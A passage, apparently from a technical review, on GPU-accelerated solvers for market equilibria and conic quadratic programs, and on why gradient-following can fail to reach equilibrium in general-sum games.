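pⱼ ← pⱼ + σ[Σᵢ (2xᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ′) − 1],

where σ is a step size. The price rises if demand, projected one round ahead, exceeds the single unit on sale. Each buyer then adjusts their purchases to the new prices, separately from the other buyers. Liu and colleagues solved markets with up to tens of millions of variables this way.

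Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity*, extend the approach to a wider class of problems. On a market with ten million buyers, their solver was the only one in the comparison that reached the optimum. Eight GPUs were up to 7.97 times as fast as one. However, the method needs many iterations, averaging about 26,000 for an accuracy of 10⁻⁴ and 687,000 for 10⁻⁸ on a set of quadratic problems.

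These methods converge because the market equilibrium minimises a single convex function. In a general-sum game, following gradients can lead away from the equilibrium. In Diao and colleagues' example, the slope of player 1's cost is x + y and that of player 2's cost is y + 2x. At x = 1 and y = −1.5, these slopes are −0.5 and 0.5, so player 1 raises x and player 2 lowers y. Both keep moving further from the equilibrium at zero. Newton's method solves x + y = 0 and y + 2x = 0 together and reaches the equilibrium in one step. A method that avoids solving the linear system can therefore fail to converge.

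Fridovich-Keil tested GPUs on trajectory games and quadratic programmes, while the market and optimisation solvers ran on single-objective problems. None of these tests covered general-sum stochastic games with finite states, so the speed-ups may not carry over to those games.

A GPU could plausibly help most with the large, dense calculations in these games, such as the Jacobians of random games or the averages over other players' actions in games with many players. The work is less regular when each state can lead to only a few next states, at least until fill-in makes the matrix dense.
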